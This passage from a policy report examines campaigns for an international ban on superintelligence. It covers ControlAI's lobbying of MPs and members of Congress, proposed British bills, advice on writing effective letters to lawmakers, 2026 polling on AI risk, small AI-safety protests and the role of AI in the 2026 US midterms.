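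The count covers meetings with ministers, while ControlAI mostly briefs MPs and peers outside the government, so the count does not measure the two sides' total effort. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies that employ thousands of people and understand the technology. But ministers and their officials write most bills and negotiate treaties, and Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have the most influence at that early stage.

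American companies also employ many lobbyists. In 2024, Amazon had 126 federal lobbyists, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, according to figures García Martínez quotes, though they handled many subjects besides AI. ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, over about nine months with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee.

### What the briefings have led to

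Members of the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. ControlAI says its work led to both. Ministers had to answer questions on the record about whether the government would consider a ban, but their position did not change.

With ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports the group, proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill on March 18. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm to life, critical infrastructure or national security. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

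Sobel's September bill to ban superintelligence goes further. ControlAI drafted it, and it would back the ban with criminal offenses punishable by large fines or prison, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

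PauseAI UK, better known for street protests, also lobbies politicians. It wants a global pause on AI development under an international AI safety agency. In August 2025 it published a letter from 63 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter contributed, though Google may have planned this anyway. Google could give such access without a new law or another country's consent.

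In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, and the witnesses included three critics of AI companies: Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. ControlAI credits its own work for the hearings, which do not bind the Canadian government, and has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

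None of the British or Canadian proposals is known to have become law. Of the campaigns described here, the Big Ask, a climate campaign, has the clearest link to an act of Parliament.

### From a signature to a negotiating position

ControlAI plans to persuade politicians in many countries that superintelligence threatens national security, so that their governments form a coalition strong enough to prevent its development. The group has made progress in persuading politicians, but several steps remain between a politician's signature and a government's proposal at an international conference.

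In Britain, ministers negotiate treaties and must lay them before Parliament before ratifying them. The Commons can delay ratification, but MPs can't use that power to make a minister propose an agency. They can put pressure on ministers through questions, debates and the threat of defeat on other bills, but 46 MPs from several parties pose little threat to a government with a large majority. Sobel's bill would make it a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban, but a minister could meet that duty by raising the subject at a summit, even if the United States refused.

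The United States gives its Senate more power, since two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. But the president decides whether to negotiate one, and President Trump opposes global control of AI. Letters to senators could help win approval for a treaty or pass a domestic law, but they can't make an unwilling president begin talks.

Some British supporters see signs that their message has reached the top of the government. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Fortune it was significant that the new prime minister's AI minister would attend cabinet (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Berger also wants heavy investment in British AI, so a minister could satisfy part of her agenda while ignoring the call for limits.

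Burnham set out his Manchester Compact after a warning from the government's own AI Security Institute. That fits the finding that legislators may trust their own staff more than outside advocates. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May. The group's work may have made the institute's warning easier to accept, but no public record shows that it did.

The countries where ControlAI works do not stand out in international talks either. Canada signed both the Finland–Norway call for control of frontier AI and the Paris Declaration. Germany signed only the call, Britain only the declaration, and the United States neither. ControlAI does not list Finland or Norway, which launched the call, among the countries where it briefs politicians. Private papers might one day reveal that pressure from MPs changed a minister's position, but until then the link between the briefings and government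 policy remains a plausible guess.

### What a useful letter contains

A useful letter goes to the writer's own representative and gives the writer's address, because British MPs normally help only their own constituents. It should be short and explain in the writer's own words why the subject matters to them. Lawyers for British councils say the average complaint has grown from about two pages to about 20 since people began using chatbots, according to Media Drum World. An employment adviser told the *Guardian* that many AI-written complaints to employers don't say what the sender wants.

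The letter should make one request that the politician can carry out. A politician once interrupted García Martínez's briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now suggests a next step early in the conversation. Someone in Leeds who wants an agency could ask their MP to write to the technology secretary to ask whether Britain would give up independent checks in return for American or Chinese support for the Manchester Compact, and to forward the reply. An American could ask a senator to support or oppose Bernie Sanders's bill when he reintroduces it in January. Both of Bergan's experiments involved a specific bill that legislators were about to vote on.

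Citing evidence helps, especially when writing to a politician who disagrees. Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan asked elected local officials across the United States to judge an imaginary email about raising the minimum wage. Officials thought less of a writer who disagreed with them. They were more likely to believe that the writer understood the issue if the email summarized and cited a study, which worked better than claiming to have "read a lot." It did not make the writer seem less sincere or less representative. The experiment measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their votes, but adding a citation takes little effort. For an email about AI, the UN scientific panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in would be a good choice, because neither a campaign group nor an AI company wrote it.

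People who have never written to a lawmaker have no reason to be put off. First-time users of WriteToThem are more likely than others to get a response, possibly because they send more casework. A writer who gets only a form reply can ask for a meeting, preferably with a few other constituents who want the same thing. Congressional staff ranked such visits above every kind of letter.

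## Public opinion, protest and elections

Few people write to a lawmaker, so politicians also watch polls, protests and elections. In 2026, American polls found that large majorities worried about AI and wanted stricter rules. But a widely supported measure can still decide few votes, because voters care more about other issues. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue its salience.

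### What people told pollsters

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who felt more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in summer 2023. It was 52 percent again in June 2026, when only 9 percent felt more excited. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults surveyed by Gallup and Bentley University now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

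In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast," compared with about half of Republicans.

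Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival," though only 38 percent were very concerned. In a Politico poll two weeks earlier, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent said yes when the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely. That poll ended in early June, before the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident may explain part of the gap.

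In a Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14 percent preferred the present pace and 5 percent a faster one. In the same poll, 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. Similarly, most of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI down, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

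Voters who want both things might like an agreement that slowed China too, but few pollsters offer them that choice.

Opinion in other Western countries is close to American opinion. In mid-September, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico. In each country, between 45 and 51 percent wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, while 31 to 40 percent wanted it to continue. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, with 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent against.

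People in China seem much less worried. In a survey by University College London, fewer than 10 percent of Chinese respondents feared that AI would make it harder to find a job, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They may still want rules, since 85 percent of students at elite Chinese universities agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2024). Neither result shows whether people in China would accept foreign inspectors. Respondents may also be reluctant to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

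### Support for an international agency

The most direct test of opinion on an AI agency is a February 2024 University of Maryland survey of 3,610 registered voters, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024). Respondents first read that some experts feared uncontrollable AI and that others called this fear unrealistic. They then read about a treaty under which member states would write rules for large AI projects, and an international agency would inspect the projects and help fix problems. After judging an argument for the treaty and one against it, 77 percent wanted the United States to work toward it, including 84 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans.

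This method shows what voters might think after some study, but in a real debate they would also hear from party leaders. Republican support might be lower now that President Trump has made rejecting global control of AI a policy of his government.

The Program for Public Consultation's later survey, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,202 adults about a treaty banning killer robots, with a UN agency to inspect members' weapons. Respondents read that countries that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage, and that America "should not tie our arm behind our back." Trump's officials would probably stress this argument. Sixty percent of respondents found it convincing, but 74 percent still favored the treaty. In 2024, 81 percent of registered voters had favored it, but the 2025 sample also included people who were not registered, so support may not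 have fallen.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, found weaker support for international cooperation. In its 2026 publication *The AI Safety Majority*, 55 percent of 1,007 likely voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 percent opposed it. Only 49 percent of Republicans were in favor. The measure did worst of the 15 that the institute compared by party.

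| Survey | Measure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Kull and colleagues, February 2024 | Government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% |
| | An international agency to inspect large AI projects | 77% |
| | A new federal agency for AI | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% |
| | Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% |
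| | Coordinating with allies on standards | 55% |

An international agency was slightly more popular than a federal one in the first survey, but cooperation was much less popular than domestic rules in the second. Briefed voters may like a concrete agency better than a vague promise to coordinate. Two years of rivalry with China may also have changed some minds.

Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety standards. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 percent of likely voters supported Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill and 25 percent opposed it. Some of those supporters would probably switch to a milder bill if Congress offered one.

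### How much people care

Jain found that 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Among the 27 percent who thought extinction by AI was likely, about one in 13 did so, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly ending the constitutional right would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. If he is right, opinion on AI could also shift quickly after a disaster, and earlier polls would not show by how much.

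### The marches

People who march care more about an issue than most people who answer a poll, but few people have marched about frontier AI so far. PauseAI UK marched in London in February 2026 and again in November. A couple of hundred people joined the February march, which passed the offices of AI companies in King's Cross. Stop The AI Race, a group that wants a treaty between the United States and China, announced rallies in about 20 cities for November 14. Between 100 and 150 people gathered in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

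If each of the 20 rallies had drawn 150 people, the total would have been 3,000. By comparison, about a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982.

A 2017 experiment by Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave suggests why the size of a protest matters. They showed Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration and varied four features that the sociologist Charles Tilly had identified: the protesters' worthiness (whether they seemed respectable), unity, numbers and commitment. Numbers and unity had the most influence. Politicians who saw a large or united crowd gave the issue more importance, moved closer to the protesters' position and were readier to act, whatever their earlier views. But the experiment measured what politicians intended just after watching a report, and a crowd of 150 may never appear on the news.

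AI protesters could be more united in their demands. PauseAI wants a worldwide pause, Stop The AI Race wants a treaty between two countries, and many people who protest against data centers want the company to build somewhere else. A politician who treats them as one movement won't know which demand to respond to.

Small rallies can still be useful if people keep organizing afterward. Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on April 15, 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, so the researchers could compare similar areas with larger and smaller crowds. Where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. AI protesters lack the support the Tea Party had from conservative media and a major political party.

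### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

A few activists have gone further than marching. In September 2025, some went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members of StopAI, which wants a permanent ban on the most advanced AI systems, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

Such tactics may increase support for moderate campaigners, even if the moderates fear being discredited by them. In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people became more supportive of a movement's moderate wing after reading about a radical wing that used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked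 London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the much milder Friends of the Earth. People weren't randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, so this change could have had other causes.

However, in 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking highways, made people less supportive of the movement behind them. The results are compatible if the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, which may be difficult when the groups have names as similar as PauseAI, StopAI and Stop The AI Race.

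### The 2026 midterms

AI was a new subject in the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Congress or the states could act on all of these issues without consulting another country.

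Data centers were the part of AI most visible to voters. More than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). CBS concluded that this opposition helped Democratic candidates, since most opponents voted for Democrats. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had made data centers central to their campaigns.

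The evidence that the issue changed votes is weaker. According to CBS News (2026), voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten also named government corruption and the cost of living. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that when voters had to pick a single issue, about 40 percent chose the economy and 30 percent chose the state of democracy. Many opponents of data centers would have voted for Democrats anyway because they disliked Trump.

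Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Before the election, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) had suggested that fear of AI could influence the result, citing a poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligence. But a poll that measures only opposition can't predict how people will vote.

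Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to help candidates who favored light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements were about immigration and never mentioned AI, which suggests that the fund doubted its main cause would win votes.

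Transformer reported that the industry's groups did poorly and the safety groups did well. These results should make politicians less afraid of the industry's money, but they do not show that the safety groups' money won seats, because donors often support candidates who are already likely to win.

### From anger at home to an agency abroad

Public anger about AI may produce only domestic laws. Voters complain about jobs, household bills and chatbots, which national politicians can address and take credit for. An international agency would offer those politicians slower and less visible benefits. Congress can write a law on its own initiative, but it can't open treaty talks.

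Public First's poll is some evidence for this claim. Support for a pause differed by no more than six points across the six countries, but their governments acted differently. Canada, for example, signed both the Finland–Norway call and the Paris Declaration, while the United States signed neither. Public opinion can't explain these differences, so the governments' diplomatic interests probably mattered more.

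People angry about a danger at home can still demand an agreement with a foreign rival, as they did in the nuclear freeze movement. In 1982, voters in nine American states approved referendums calling for a freeze by both superpowers. The referendums did not bind President Reagan, but they showed politicians how many people wanted a freeze.

Domestic law can also create demand for international rules. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1986, an American industry group endorsed international limits, partly because it feared that Congress would otherwise impose stricter rules on American companies alone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year.

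The claim will look stronger if the new Congress passes safety rules for AI companies but drops the Sanders–Casar bill's commitment to seek a worldwide ban. A bipartisan resolution urging the president to negotiate with China would count against it, especially if members from competitive districts campaigned on the resolution in 2028.

Pollsters could test the claim sooner by showing voters pairs of imaginary candidates whose positions on the economy, immigration and AI vary at random. Some candidates would promise only American AI rules, and others would also promise an agreement with China. If the candidates who promised both won as many votes, politicians would have less reason to stop at domestic law.

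The companies' behavior may be the best sign of whether AI regulation is following the path of the ozone treaty. It will be if Congress binds OpenAI and Google but not their Chinese rivals, and the two companies then lobby for an international agency with power over everyone.
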